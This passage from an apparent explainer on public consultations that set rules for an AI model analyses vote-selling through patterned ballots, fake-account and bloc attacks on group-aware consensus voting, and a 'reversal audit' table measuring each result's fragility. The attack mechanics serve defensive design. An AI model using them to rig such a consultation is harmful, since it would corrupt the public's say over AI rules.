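Waiting to publish ballots doesn't stop people from selling votes, because even a ballot without a name can show a buyer how the seller voted. The buyer can tell the seller how to answer ten unimportant statements and later look for that pattern in the data. With three possible answers to each statement, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 patterns, enough to give every participant in a large consultation a different one. A distinctive ballot could also identify an honest participant to someone who knows a few of their views.

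A convener could publish the code and the totals for each statement and group, and show individual ballots only to an independent auditor. That would make receipts useless, but the public would have to trust the auditor. The auditor should come from outside the AI developer, since the developer has an interest in which rules its model gets.

### A reversal audit

A convener can also report how fragile each result is, even without knowing which accounts are fake. A reversal audit gives the smallest number of opponents who would have to join, or supporters who would have to leave, for each adopted statement to fail. Academics have run a similar test on Chatbot Arena's ranking.

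The table shows an audit of the 100 honest participants in the worked example, with an added borderline statement supported by 54 of the 60 people in one opinion group and 33 of the 40 in the other. Everyone votes on every statement, the groups stay fixed, and the GAC pass mark is 0.723.

| Statement, with support in each camp | Majority: opponents added or supporters removed | GAC: opponents added | GAC: supporters removed |
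|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty (100% and 100%) | 100 | 16 | No number short of a whole camp |
| Widely supported (95% and 90%) | 86 | 8 | 24 |
| Borderline (90% and 82.5%) | 74 | 2 | 5 |
| Divisive (95% and 30%) | 38 | Not adopted | Not adopted |
| Common good (100% and 0%) | 20 | Not adopted | Not adopted |

Under majority rule, adding an opponent has the same effect as removing a supporter, but under GAC it does far more damage. Because no one opposes honesty, support for it stays unanimous however many supporters leave.

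The number of supporters removed shows whether fake accounts could have made a statement pass. If the convener believes that at most five of the 100 accounts are fake, honesty and the widely supported statement still pass, whichever accounts are fake. The borderline statement would fail if all five were supporters in the smaller camp, so the convener could mark it as provisional or put it to a fresh random sample. It is even more vulnerable to a bloc, because its score falls to 0.72 if one member of the smaller camp switches from agreeing to disagreeing.

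The convener should audit rejected statements as well as adopted ones, because an audit of adopted statements alone would miss every successful veto. After the eight-account attack, the widely supported statement is no longer on the list, but removing one of its opponents would put it back. The divisive statement's rejection is safe, because that statement would pass only if 25 of its 28 opponents in the smaller camp were removed.

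In Polis, adding or removing accounts can also change the opinion groups, so the auditor has to recompute them each time and may find that fewer accounts are enough to change the result. With a fixed-length list, the auditor has to check whether a change to one statement's score moves another statement on or off the list. The auditor should keep the audit results private until voting closes, since an attacker could use them to work out exactly how many accounts to buy.
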